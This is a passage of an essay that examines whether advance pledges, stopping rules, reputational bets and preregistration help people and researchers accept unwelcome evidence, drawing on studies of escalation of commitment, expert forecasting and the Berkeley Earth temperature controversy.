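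Those two influences are easy to confuse, because people tend to believe what they would like to be true. A voter may support a policy and also expect it to work. If a study then finds that it failed, the voter's low opinion of the study could come from either attitude. The expectation may justify some of that doubt, since surprising results deserve more of it, but the preference does not. The researchers estimated the two influences separately and found that preferences had an effect of their own.

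*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), a dissertation by one of these researchers on the same kind of experiment, presents the method as a remedy for bias as well as a way of measuring it. A drawback of the remedy is that it stops people from using a result to detect a mistake. If a vet's scales show that a cat weighs 40 kilograms, nobody should trust the reading just because the scales looked fine that morning. Someone who had promised to trust it would be committed to accepting that weight.

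So not every change of opinion about a study's quality is bias. A sensible compromise is for people to rate the method in advance and, if they later lower the rating, to name a specific fault that someone else can check. The vet, for example, could test the scales with a known weight. A good escape clause works the same way, and this approach would have made Watts's reversal easier to assess. He had in effect approved the Berkeley study before seeing its result, but he never said which features of the method he approved or what might change his mind about them.

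Hiring provides an older example of people adjusting their standards to fit the answer they want. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found that people choosing between male and female applicants decided that the job called for whatever qualifications the applicant of their preferred gender had, rather than just thinking less of the other applicant's qualifications. When participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

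Hiring criteria, like the trigger in a pledge, determine in advance which facts will count. Participants who had already set their criteria could still prefer a man, but they could no longer present that preference as a judgment about what the job required.

Committing to hiring criteria in advance can only prevent discrimination that would otherwise have happened, and participants in such experiments may not always discriminate against women. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues argue in *Creative destruction in science* that replications should test rival theories alongside the original one. For hiring decisions, their rival theories include that liberal ideals influence people's choices and that participants guess the study's purpose. Either could lead people to favour women, or to treat applicants equally, whether or not they had committed to any criteria. Uhlmann and Cohen's result is therefore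 better evidence of how committing first can work than of how much it would help a typical employer.

### From survey answers to public promises

In Lilley and Wheaton's survey, respondents who had said that a fact would change their mind only had to choose the same point on a scale again to keep their word. They lost almost nothing by doing so, so under the earlier model of when pledgers keep their word, even a slight wish to be consistent could have been enough. A company deciding whether to give up its only product faces a far stronger temptation to break its word.

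The respondents also made their commitments to researchers, not to anyone whose opinion they cared about. An audience could strengthen the effect, because other people would remember the pledge and could object if the pledger broke it. But an audience could also weaken the effect. If beliefs are partly a way of belonging to a group, as Lilley and Wheaton assume in their model, someone who accepts an unwelcome result in front of that group gives up more than someone who ticks a box in private.

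Deutsch and Gerard varied how public a commitment was, but their participants committed to an answer, not to a way of responding to evidence. Researchers could ask people how they would respond if a fact turned out to be true, and randomly assign them to answer in private or in front of people from their own political side. If those who answered publicly were more likely to respond as they had said they would once they learned the fact was true, that would be direct evidence in favour of making pledges public.

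The survey also left respondents no room to dispute whether the condition had been met, because the actual FBI figure was 13.5, exactly as the hypothetical question had specified. Real results seldom match what people imagined beforehand so closely. A trial may miss its main goal but appear to help some patients, or a study may use a slightly different method from the one the pledger expected. The pledger can then say that this was not the result they had promised to accept, much as respondents could give their old opinion on a related question without contradicting themselves.

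Most of these participants also did not have to act on their new beliefs. They only reported opinions, rated studies or assessed their own abilities. Experiments on failing projects are a harder test in this respect, because participants must decide whether to keep spending money.

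## Does setting a stopping rule in advance make people abandon failing projects?

People who have put money into a failing project often respond to bad news by putting in more. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) defines as a tendency to persist with failing courses of action. Staw (1981) gave the Vietnam War as an example. In July 1965 the American diplomat George Ball warned President Johnson that, even after terrible losses, "humiliation would be more likely than the achievement of our objectives", but the United States fought on for years.

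Examples like this are easy to find once we know how things ended, and Staw asked whether they show a real pattern of error or only hindsight. He had run an experiment in 1976 to find out. Business students played an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first sum, while others were told that someone else had chosen. They then learned how that division had performed and divided a second sum between the two. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for this well-known result.

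The usual explanation for continuing a failing project is self-justification, meaning that people don't want to admit they wasted the money already spent. If that is right, a stopping rule should help, because someone who agreed in advance when to stop can present stopping as carrying out the plan.

### Executives and a failed launch

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, had senior executives decide whether to continue with a failing new product. The researchers tested five ways of making the executives more willing to drop it. Better information did not help much, and neither did having executives write their own stopping rule at launch.

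The two methods that worked best were having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule the researchers had set, and having a new person take over the decision on whether to stop. The new decision maker did slightly better than the fixed rule, but neither method removed the bias completely.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), a follow-up study, found a large bias. In the control group, 14 of the 41 executives (34%) continued with the product, compared with 45% to 100% in the other conditions. All 20 academic experts shown the same financial information chose to stop. Since a third of the control group also made the wrong choice, some of the bad decisions in the study can be explained without escalation.

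This is discouraging for acceptance pledges, because most pledgers write their own. Watts and Amylyx both did.

### How optimism gets into the rule

An executive who writes their own stopping rule may set the limit too low, or may set a sensible limit and then ignore it. The follow-up study suggests that setting the limit too low is a serious risk.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave 142 MBA students and middle managers a case about a company that makes valves for controlling truck emissions. The company could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve, and an analyst's report made the investment look profitable. Two years later, the valve's market share was well below forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The market had grown faster than expected and the sales force was happy, but market share mattered most to the product's success. A revised forecast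 showed that the company would do better to withdraw the valve and sell the equipment. Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 (52%) chose to keep the valve.

Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, on the understanding that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others had only given anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and had then supposedly spent the two years on a different project. The first group was more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how participants now rated the product's prospects (p = 0.12). They concluded that the main cause was early optimism, which people failed to revise enough after the bad news, whether or not they had made the original decision. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest separate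 effect of having made the decision.

If early optimism is the main problem, launch is a bad time for managers to write a stopping rule. Suppose a product needs 20% of the market to be worth keeping. A manager who expects 35% may think of 12% as a cautious limit. If the product then gets 15%, the manager can follow the rule while the company loses money, and anyone who checks whether the manager kept the promise will find nothing wrong. Someone who never shared the optimism is less likely to set the limit too low.

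The same finding complicates the advice to bring in a new decision maker. The uninvolved participants in the valve study had formed a good opinion of the product before the bad news arrived, and many of them kept that opinion afterwards. A colleague who has heard for two years that a product is promising may be little more likely to abandon it than the person who launched it.

### Just missing the limit

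People may also disregard a limit that someone else has set. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) adapted the valve case for 128 MBA students. Some learned that the product's market share had to be at least 25%, and the rest heard of no such limit. The share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two, which was below the limit. Yet 72.6% of the students who knew about the limit chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those who didn't.

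In a second experiment, Liang lowered the limit to 10% and stated explicitly that the company should end the project if the share fell below it. The final share was 9.5%. Again, more students continued the project with the rule (60%) than without it (42.9%), although the difference was only marginally significant.

The table shows the share of students who continued in each experiment, separating those who had launched the product themselves from those who took it over afterwards.

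| Decision maker | Limit 25%, result 23.75%: no rule | Limit 25%, result 23.75%: rule | Limit 10%, result 9.5%: no rule | Limit 10%, result 9.5%: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the product | 66.7% | 76.7% | 60% | 65% |
| Took over later | 35.5% | 68.8% | 25% | 56% |

The rule made no significant difference to students who had launched the product, most of whom continued with or without it. New decision makers usually stopped when they had no rule, but the rule made them less likely to stop, which removed most of the benefit of bringing them in. Boulding and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a fixed rule and a new decision maker each helped.

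Liang's explanation is that a limit turns into a goal, and people become more determined as they get close to a goal. Students who knew the limit did rate the product's performance as less bad and its goal as more attainable. But those ratings may also have been reasonable, because managers who set a minimum of 25% presumably think 25% is acceptable, so 23.75% doesn't look like a disaster. Students who weren't given a minimum could compare the result only with the company's original, higher hopes.

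Both experiments tested only products that fell just below their limits. A product that fell far below its limit might have produced the opposite result. In the second experiment, 121 students should have remained after Liang excluded those who chose not to launch, but the reported percentages and test statistics fit a sample of only 94.

The results may also conflict with the earlier study's partly because Liang told students about a company rule, whereas Boulding and colleagues had executives commit themselves to one. People may feel less bound by a rule they have only heard about than by one they have agreed to follow. That would support the use of pledges, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for us to be sure.

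Near misses are probably common in real evaluations, and when a pledge names a threshold, it is tempting for the pledger to argue that the result was almost good enough. Amylyx's trial failed too clearly for the company to argue this.

### Targets and spending limits

Other researchers have had better results with limits. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. The other two were making failure less threatening and judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

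Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried and failed to replicate part of this study in 2021, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and didn't find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation. They were studying accountability, so their failure doesn't count directly against minimum targets, but it is a reason to be careful with the original results.

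People can also respond to limits they set for themselves. Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024), in *Hard vs. soft commitments*, had 1,527 people representative of the clients of a large French betting company play a risk-taking game. Asking players to set a limit made them take fewer risks, even when the limit wasn't binding. The researchers suggest that people feel uncomfortable departing from a standard they have set themselves.

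One likely reason self-written rules did so little for the executives is that they are much harder to write than a gambler's limit. A gambler's limit concerns the gambler's own behaviour, and it is obvious when someone has exceeded it. An executive has to work out which sales figure or market share would make a product not worth keeping, which requires a good understanding of the business and an unbiased view of the product. A fixed rule removes that work, but it helps only if whoever wrote it knew enough to set the right limit.

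Stating in advance what will happen if a target is missed may also matter. Simonson and Staw's targets came with a consequence, a change of policy. A manager who writes down only that a market share below 20% would be "disappointing" has left the decision for later. But Liang's second experiment shows that a stated consequence isn't always enough.

The gamblers' limits worked even though there was no serious penalty for breaking them. But keeping to the limits probably required little sacrifice, as did giving the answers in Lilley and Wheaton's survey.

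### Does it help if other people know the limit?

Simonson and Staw cite a 1979 experiment by Brockner, Shaw and Rubin as evidence that setting limits can reduce escalation. Even if it can, we wouldn't know from that alone whether people need to tell anyone else their limit.

Other people's opinions can make it harder to stop. In *Face-saving and entrapment*, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) used experiments to examine the role of saving face in what they called entrapping conflicts, in which people who have invested a lot in a goal feel they must justify it by investing more, even when they are unlikely to succeed. A manager may look foolish for cancelling a product in front of colleagues, but can still hope to be proved right if the product continues.

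When the audience arrives also seems to matter. In experiments by Brockner (1982), an audience influenced people when it appeared late in the process but not when it appeared early. Brockner suggests that economic considerations matter more at the beginning and the wish to save face matters more later, though he also discusses other explanations.

If he is right, the start of a project is a good time to set a limit, because people are then thinking mostly about money. Announcing the limit might also let them stop later without losing face, unless the colleagues watching want the project to survive.

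### Plans to stop and plans to think

Psychologists have also studied commitments of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". An acceptance pledge with a clear trigger and response is one of these. Doerflinger et al. (2016) explain that planning in advance makes people more likely to take an intended action at the critical moment. With only a general intention to be sensible about bad news, people have to notice the moment themselves and then work out what to do.

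Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) compared people who planned to switch strategy after disappointing feedback on a task with people who planned to think about how their strategy had been going. Those who had planned to switch did so even if their results had recently been improving, while those who had planned to think took the improvement into account. Doerflinger's team also found that planning to deliberate made people adjust their decisions more to new information.

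A plan to reconsider a project is therefore better than a plan to abandon it when the first bad news may be misleading. A company that plans to drop a product after one poor month could wrongly drop it just as sales are recovering.

Given time to think, people may find excuses, as Kahneman and Treisman did. People probably care much less about a strategy in a laboratory task than scientists do about their own theories or executives do about their products. For someone with a lot to lose, a plan to act, with a narrow escape clause, seems safer than a plan to think.

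### Who says that things have gone wrong?

Handing the decision to someone new avoids some of these problems. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation rather than a laboratory, and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. A new decision maker may not always be necessary, however. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) reported results that went against the usual pattern for projects with real options, which managers can adjust or abandon as they learn more.

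McNamara (2002) cites field data suggesting that banks reduced their commitment to losing decisions after a change of top managers. The paper then examines two remedies used in bank lending: monitoring risky loans more closely and giving them to a different decision maker. However, staff avoided acknowledging that a borrower's position had deteriorated when doing so would trigger either measure.

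The bank had decided in advance what would happen to a deteriorating loan, but it still relied on its staff to report the deterioration, and they had something to lose by reporting it. A company that has promised to withdraw a drug if a trial fails has a similar reason to call the trial inconclusive.

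## Do experts and commentators change their minds as much as they said they would?

Unlike bank staff who report a bad loan, political experts who answered an anonymous survey had very little to lose by admitting that a forecast had been wrong, but many still resisted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected their forecasts over almost 20 years for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In part of the project, he compared how much experts changed their minds with how much their own earlier answers implied they should.

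Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. One question might be whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

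### Reputational bets

Tetlock called these comparisons reputational bets. An expert first said how confident they were in their own view of a situation. They then said how likely a certain outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Tetlock could use these numbers in Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the expert should be after each possible outcome. Once the outcome was known, he asked the expert how confident they now were.

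How much experts changed their minds depended heavily on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's essay: foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, and hedgehogs, who have one big idea and apply it everywhere. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by about 19%. Both Collins and LeCompte give these figures, LeCompte in a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, *Expert Political Judgment*. For forecasts that came true, LeCompte gives figures of 60% for foxes and 80% for hedgehogs.

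The table applies these averages to the earlier example of an expert who is 70% sure of a theory. The expert gives an event a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the theory fails the test if the event happens and passes if it doesn't.

| | Belief after the theory fails | Belief after the theory passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 37% | 90% |
| Typical fox | 50% | 82% |
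| Typical hedgehog | 64% | 86% |

Hedgehogs learned a lot from success and very little from failure, so a mixed record could make them more confident. Suppose the theory faces two tests like this one, passing one and failing the other. The two results cancel out, so the expert should finish at 70%, as sure as before. A typical fox would finish at 65% or 68%, depending on which result came first, and a typical hedgehog at 81% or 83%. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs even grew more confident after a single failure.

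When making forecasts, experts also tended to forget that their theory might be wrong. The expert in the example should give the event a probability of 38%, which allows for the theory being right or wrong. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct, which here would mean saying 20%. A commentator's public forecast can therefore sound much more confident than their doubts justify. To work out how much a failed forecast should change a commentator's beliefs, one also needs to know how confident they were in their theory and how likely they thought the event would be if it were wrong.

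### What experts said when they were wrong

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used after a failed forecast. Some said the test had been logically flawed, or that an unlikely outside shock had upset a sound prediction. Others said the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Experts also blamed bad luck, or argued that nobody can predict politics anyway. A few of these arguments were more about values than facts. For example, an expert might say they had made "the right mistake" because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous.

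Any of these defences can be correct. If an expert predicts that a government will fall and it survives by a single vote, the result is probably weaker evidence against the expert's theory than an easy win would have been. The defences are suspicious because many experts said that their own forecasts had nearly come true, but almost nobody made the same excuse for people who had predicted something else.

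Tetlock also tried giving forecasters partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, since they had more misses, but they caught up with the foxes only when he made the credit implausibly generous.

Hedgehogs had a better argument for treating unwelcome evidence harshly. They said that challenges to established knowledge should face extra scrutiny, which is reasonable up to a point. But someone who scrutinised the evidence carefully would be moved more by a good study than by a bad one. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs responded less than foxes did to the quality of evidence that challenged their beliefs, so careful scrutiny can't fully explain their resistance.

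Some experts didn't need an excuse because they misremembered their predictions. They recalled giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Collins notes that others, who had at first thought they were good at forecasting, ended up sounding sceptical of its value.

A well-written pledge can block several of these escapes. A written record deals with faulty memory, and a deadline stops the pledger from saying that the event is merely late. An exact threshold makes it harder to argue about near misses, though Liang's students still treated a market share just below the limit as encouraging. Because tests are sometimes flawed, it is much harder to write a pledge that stops someone from blaming the test afterwards.

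### Psychologists who kept their word

The psychologists in McDiarmid's study did much better than the hedgehogs. They read summaries of published findings in social psychology that four large projects were about to retest. In one of the original studies, people marked where a rich or a poor person might live on a map of an imaginary city. Americans put the rich person further north, and people in Hong Kong did the opposite. The psychologists estimated the probability that each effect was real, meaning bigger than a trivial size that McDiarmid specified.

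McDiarmid randomly assigned some of the psychologists to make predictions as well. This group read how other researchers planned to repeat each study, rated the quality of the plan, and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. Between a year and 18 months later, all the psychologists saw the actual results and gave a new probability. McDiarmid did not remind them of their earlier estimates.

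The table shows the average probability that an effect was real, depending on whether the new results should have lowered or raised the psychologist's confidence.

| New results | Before | Predicted | Actual | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists lowered their confidence slightly more than they had predicted, and raised it much more than predicted, by about 12 percentage points instead of 2. After disappointing results, they changed their confidence by about 60% as much as Bayes' rule prescribed, almost the same as Tetlock's foxes. After encouraging results, they changed it by only about 40% as much as prescribed, so unlike the hedgehogs, they did not learn mainly from good news.

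But they had promised rather little. Psychologists who expected to lower their belief only to 31%, when the evidence justified 5%, could keep their word and still believe more than they should. Any pledge that lets people choose how far they will move can show whether they do what they said, but they may still move too little.

Some of that caution could be justified, because the Bayesian figure assumes that the psychologists fully trusted the new studies. To check this, McDiarmid looked at those who gave a new study the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences between it and the original. When the results should have lowered their confidence, it fell to 17% on average, compared with the 4% implied by Bayes' rule. So distrust probably explains only part of the shortfall.

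Kahneman described how he and Treisman approved tests and then found fault with them. McDiarmid also looked for this behaviour and saw little of it. Psychologists who had been confident in a finding did not clearly become more critical of the new study's quality after it went against them, and they did not see more differences between it and the original than they had before.

People's hopes for a finding mattered a little. In *Can scientists change their minds*, a commentary on the study, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) say that personal investment did not undermine updating. This is right on the simplest measure, since the psychologists who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence the most when it failed. But they had also started out more confident, so their confidence had more room to drop. When McDiarmid compared people who had started at the same level, those who wanted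 the finding to be true ended up believing it slightly more, by about two percentage points for each step on a five-point scale. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

Psychologists who considered themselves experts on motivated reasoning changed their minds no more than their colleagues did. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility shifted their views slightly further in the direction the evidence supported.

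The study may make psychologists look better than they are. As McDiarmid points out, they could easily have guessed that it was about changing one's mind, and they may have wanted to seem open-minded. Also, 482 of the 1,820 people who completed the first part did not accept the invitation to the second, and people who dislike having their beliefs tested may have been more likely to drop out.

The study could also have tested whether making a prediction changes how scientists later respond to evidence. Partly for this reason, McDiarmid included a randomly assigned group who made no predictions. A chart shows the two groups' average beliefs separately, but McDiarmid reports no statistical test of the difference. Such a test would be useful because the psychologists who made predictions committed themselves a year or more before they saw the results, much as a company does when it makes a pledge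 about a future trial.

### Reacting too strongly

Scientists can also change their minds too much. In *How do scientists update their beliefs*, Protzko and Simons (2019) studied 214 scientists who were running experiments for one or more of six projects in which many laboratories repeated the same study. Each scientist said how strongly they believed in the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing the results from all the others.

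These scientists overreacted to the data. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the original claim fell sharply, almost regardless of the size of the effect they had measured. They seem to have treated significance as settling whether the effect existed.

A single laboratory's result often doesn't justify such a large change in belief. Suppose a small study has a 40% chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. A scientist who thinks the effect is 50% likely to be real and then sees a non-significant result should lower that estimate only to about 39%, because the study would probably have found nothing either way. Dropping to 10% would be a bigger mistake than staying at 50%.

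A scientist who promises to abandon a theory if one small study finds no effect is promising to overreact, and a critic who holds them to it will make the scientist's beliefs less accurate. A promise to move to a stated probability avoids this problem if the probability is calculated correctly. A promise to act can reasonably be all-or-nothing, since a company must either sell a drug or not, but the trial should then be large enough to justify the decision.

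Protzko and Simons's participants had not said in advance how far they would change their minds, so they did not break a promise by overreacting. They may also have been an unusual group, since some scientists presumably join a project to repeat other people's experiments because they already have doubts. Those scientists may be quick to accept results that confirm their doubts.

### Why did some people move so much less than others?

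After bad news, the psychologists and the foxes made a similar share of the change they had said they would make. The hedgehogs, by contrast, barely changed their minds, and the respondents in Lilley and Wheaton's survey who learned facts about political issues didn't change theirs at all.

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Tetlock used a formula to calculate, from probabilities his experts gave, that they should drop from 70% to 37%. The experts never said they would. McDiarmid asked psychologists directly what they would believe, and they predicted a much smaller change than the formula did. If Tetlock had asked his experts the same question, they might have predicted a smaller change and kept to it. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Lilley and Wheaton also asked people directly and still found a large gap.

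Publicity doesn't explain the contrast either. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part, so their "reputational bets" didn't put their public reputations at risk. McDiarmid's psychologists were also answering a survey. The hedgehogs defended their theories without followers watching, which suggests people don't need an audience to resist unwelcome results.

Stakes may matter more, if they include pride as well as money. Collins observes that the forecasts carried no serious stakes and that many were probably made without much thought. But the experts were defending their own understanding of politics, which some had spent a career developing, while most of McDiarmid's psychologists were judging other people's findings. The small effect of personal investment in that study fits this explanation, though few participants can have had much at stake in a question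 like whether people imagine the rich living in the north of a city.

Clarity seems to me the better explanation for most of the difference.

A replication addresses the same question as the original study and produces a numerical result. A political event counts for or against a theory only if many other assumptions hold, so an expert can give up one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Someone who believes that economic sanctions bring down governments can explain a government's survival by saying that the sanctions were too weak or too recent, though the excuse about timing does not work for a completed experiment.

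Lilley and Wheaton's survey fits this pattern too. The FBI's murder figures were clear, but the opinion question was whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to more crime, and the figures for a few cities don't settle that. Still, the three studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. A better test would give the same experts clear and ambiguous evidence about the same theory.

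Tetlock thinks publicity would help if everyone agreed on the scoring. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that the organisers have defined exactly, and anyone can see who did best. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people who expect to be tested soon and publicly will make more careful claims, and that repeated losses will put them under growing pressure to reconsider.

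Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of government. Its forecasters showed very little overconfidence, about as much as weather forecasters do. They still overreacted to some news, but underreacting was a bigger problem.

These results don't isolate the effect of publicity, because the project also trained forecasters, put them in teams and selected the best. The questions were about events, and a forecaster can lower their estimate of the probability of a coup without giving up a theory they have defended in print.

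### Anthony Watts and the temperature record

Watts had organised a survey of American weather stations. In a 2009 article for the Heartland Institute, a think tank, he argued that the US temperature record was unreliable because so many stations were badly placed.

The Berkeley Earth project looked like a good test of whether experts and commentators change their minds as much as they said they would. According to RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, the project aimed to build a new, independent record of land temperatures, using more data and new statistical methods. Some people expected it to support accusations against the existing records, including those of NASA and the Climatic Research Unit in Britain.

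Watts visited the team, and on 6 March 2011 he wrote that he would accept its result "even if it proves my premise wrong". *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST* (logicman, 2011), a post on a website that rebuts climate sceptics, quotes more of the passage. Watts explained that he was taking this "bold step because the method has promise", and told his readers to ignore anyone who wanted to tear the study down before seeing the results.

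In October the team released four papers, its data and its code. RealClimate reported no discernible difference between the new temperature record and the Climatic Research Unit's. The climatologist Judith Curry, who had taken part in the project, described the results in *Berkeley Surface Temperatures* (2011) as not particularly surprising and the study as very well conducted.

Watts objected that the papers had not passed peer review. This was a fair concern, because reviewers do find mistakes, and the team had announced its findings before the reviewers had finished. But the papers were already under review, and anyone who suspected an error could check the data and code. Logicman agrees that people should be sceptical of unreviewed work, but complains that Watts did not hold work he wanted to believe to the same standard.

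Watts had a more specific objection to the paper on station quality, which compared well and badly placed stations over about 60 years. He argued that his survey could describe the stations' condition only for roughly the last 30. If he was right, this was a real fault in the comparison, but it mattered much less for the overall temperature record, which did not depend on his ratings.

His suspicion that poor siting distorts measurements also had some basis. A 2011 study that Watts co-wrote found no obvious effect of siting on the trend in average temperatures, but a reader commenting on logicman's post recalled that it did find errors in the daily highs and lows, which may have cancelled each other out by chance.

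Still, that study makes his reaction to Berkeley Earth harder to defend. The project's result agreed with the average trend in a paper he co-authored and with an earlier study that had used his data. He had good reasons to question details of the new work, but fewer to reject its main finding.

Watts could reasonably have made peer review a condition in March by promising to accept the result once a journal had published it. His readers would then have known when to expect his answer. By raising the condition in October, he left himself free to add others.

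### Why famous cases can't give a rate

We would learn very little about how often people keep their word by counting cases like this one, because people hear about some pledges much more often than others. A blogger who promises to accept a study and then attacks it makes a good story, and his critics have a reason to tell it, while someone who quietly says "I was wrong" may get no attention at all.

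Suppose 40 commentators make pledges and then face an adverse result. Thirty accept it and ten refuse, so 25% break their pledges. If journalists and critics write about eight of the refusals but only three of the acceptances, anyone relying on published cases will find eight broken pledges out of eleven, or 73%.

Commentators who attract attention are probably unusual as well. LeCompte reports that forecasters who appeared more in the media tended to be more overconfident, and that journalists preferred decisive hedgehogs to foxes who hedged. If the same is true of people who make acceptance pledges, those least likely to change their minds will be overrepresented among the best-known pledgers.

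Even with a complete list, people would disagree about how to score it. Logicman treats Watts's pledge as broken, but a defender could say that Watts was waiting for peer review and had not yet given his final answer. The pledge named no judge or deadline, so whoever compiles the list has to decide whether Watts broke it, and their decision may depend on whether they sympathise with him.

To estimate how often people keep these pledges, someone would have to record the pledges before the results arrived and then follow up on all of them, including the dull ones. Tetlock has proposed a similar clearing house that would publish forecasters' track records. He found that most people don't think such tracking is worth the trouble, or lack the resources to do it, and judge forecasters by their fame or institution. Many scientists already do something similar for their own studies by registering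 what they plan to test before they collect any data.

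## Does preregistration change what researchers do with disappointing results?

A researcher who preregisters a study posts a time-stamped plan in a public archive before seeing the data. The plan usually gives the hypotheses, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical tests. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from changing those choices, knowingly or not, until a disappointing result becomes publishable.

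Such adjustments can easily produce a positive result when there is no real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and researchers who can choose the main outcome afterwards can report that one as a success. If they have to name the main outcome in advance, the chance of a false success falls to 5%.

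Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis but not to a conclusion. A psychologist might predict that tired people give less to charity, register a comparison between people who have just done a dull task and people who haven't, and find no difference. The psychologist can report this result as planned and still explain it by saying the task wasn't tiring enough.

### When the journal commits itself too

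Researchers who preregister may still find that no journal will publish a null result, one that doesn't support the hypothesis. A Registered Report addresses this by having the journal make a promise too. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) describes the two stages. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers assess the plan, and for a replication they may include the researchers who ran the original study. If the editor approves the plan, the journal accepts the article in principle. At Stage 2, the researchers add the results and discussion, and the journal publishes the article whatever the results.

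The journal's promise holds only if the authors follow the agreed methods. Any changes to the plan must be minor and approved by the editor, but the authors can add analyses if they label them as exploratory. *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal, launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea of registered reports to the parapsychologist Martin Johnson, who introduced a similar system at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. They compared registered and unregistered articles in that journal over 17 years and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the system reduced questionable research practices.

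Under the earlier model of when pledgers keep their word, researchers have less to lose by complying when they use a Registered Report, because they no longer lose a publication by reporting a null result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

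Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of cardiovascular health. If investigators had been free to pick a main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), depending on how many of the 12 had also succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier rate, but it assumes that every investigator with a disappointing primary outcome would have switched, which is probably too cynical.

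Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later trials used a placebo slightly more often than the earlier ones (64% compared with 60%), so the change did not come from giving drugs the harder test of comparison with existing treatments. Industry helped support almost all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change.

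The dates in their data are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Most of those trials were probably under way before anyone could register them. Registering late can still restrain investigators who haven't seen the results, but some of the restraint may have come from stricter standards in general.

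### Psychology and sports science

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The ordinary articles were chosen at random, so the two groups could have differed in subject and journal as well as format. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023), a doctoral thesis, instead matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and counted every hypothesis.

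Other researchers have studied ordinary preregistration, where the journal does not promise to publish the study. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered.

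| Comparison | Measure | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, Registered Reports | Articles whose first hypothesis was supported | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony, Registered Reports | Average share of hypotheses at least partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, ordinary preregistration | Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues, ordinary preregistration | Articles with hypotheses fully supported | 46% | 57% |

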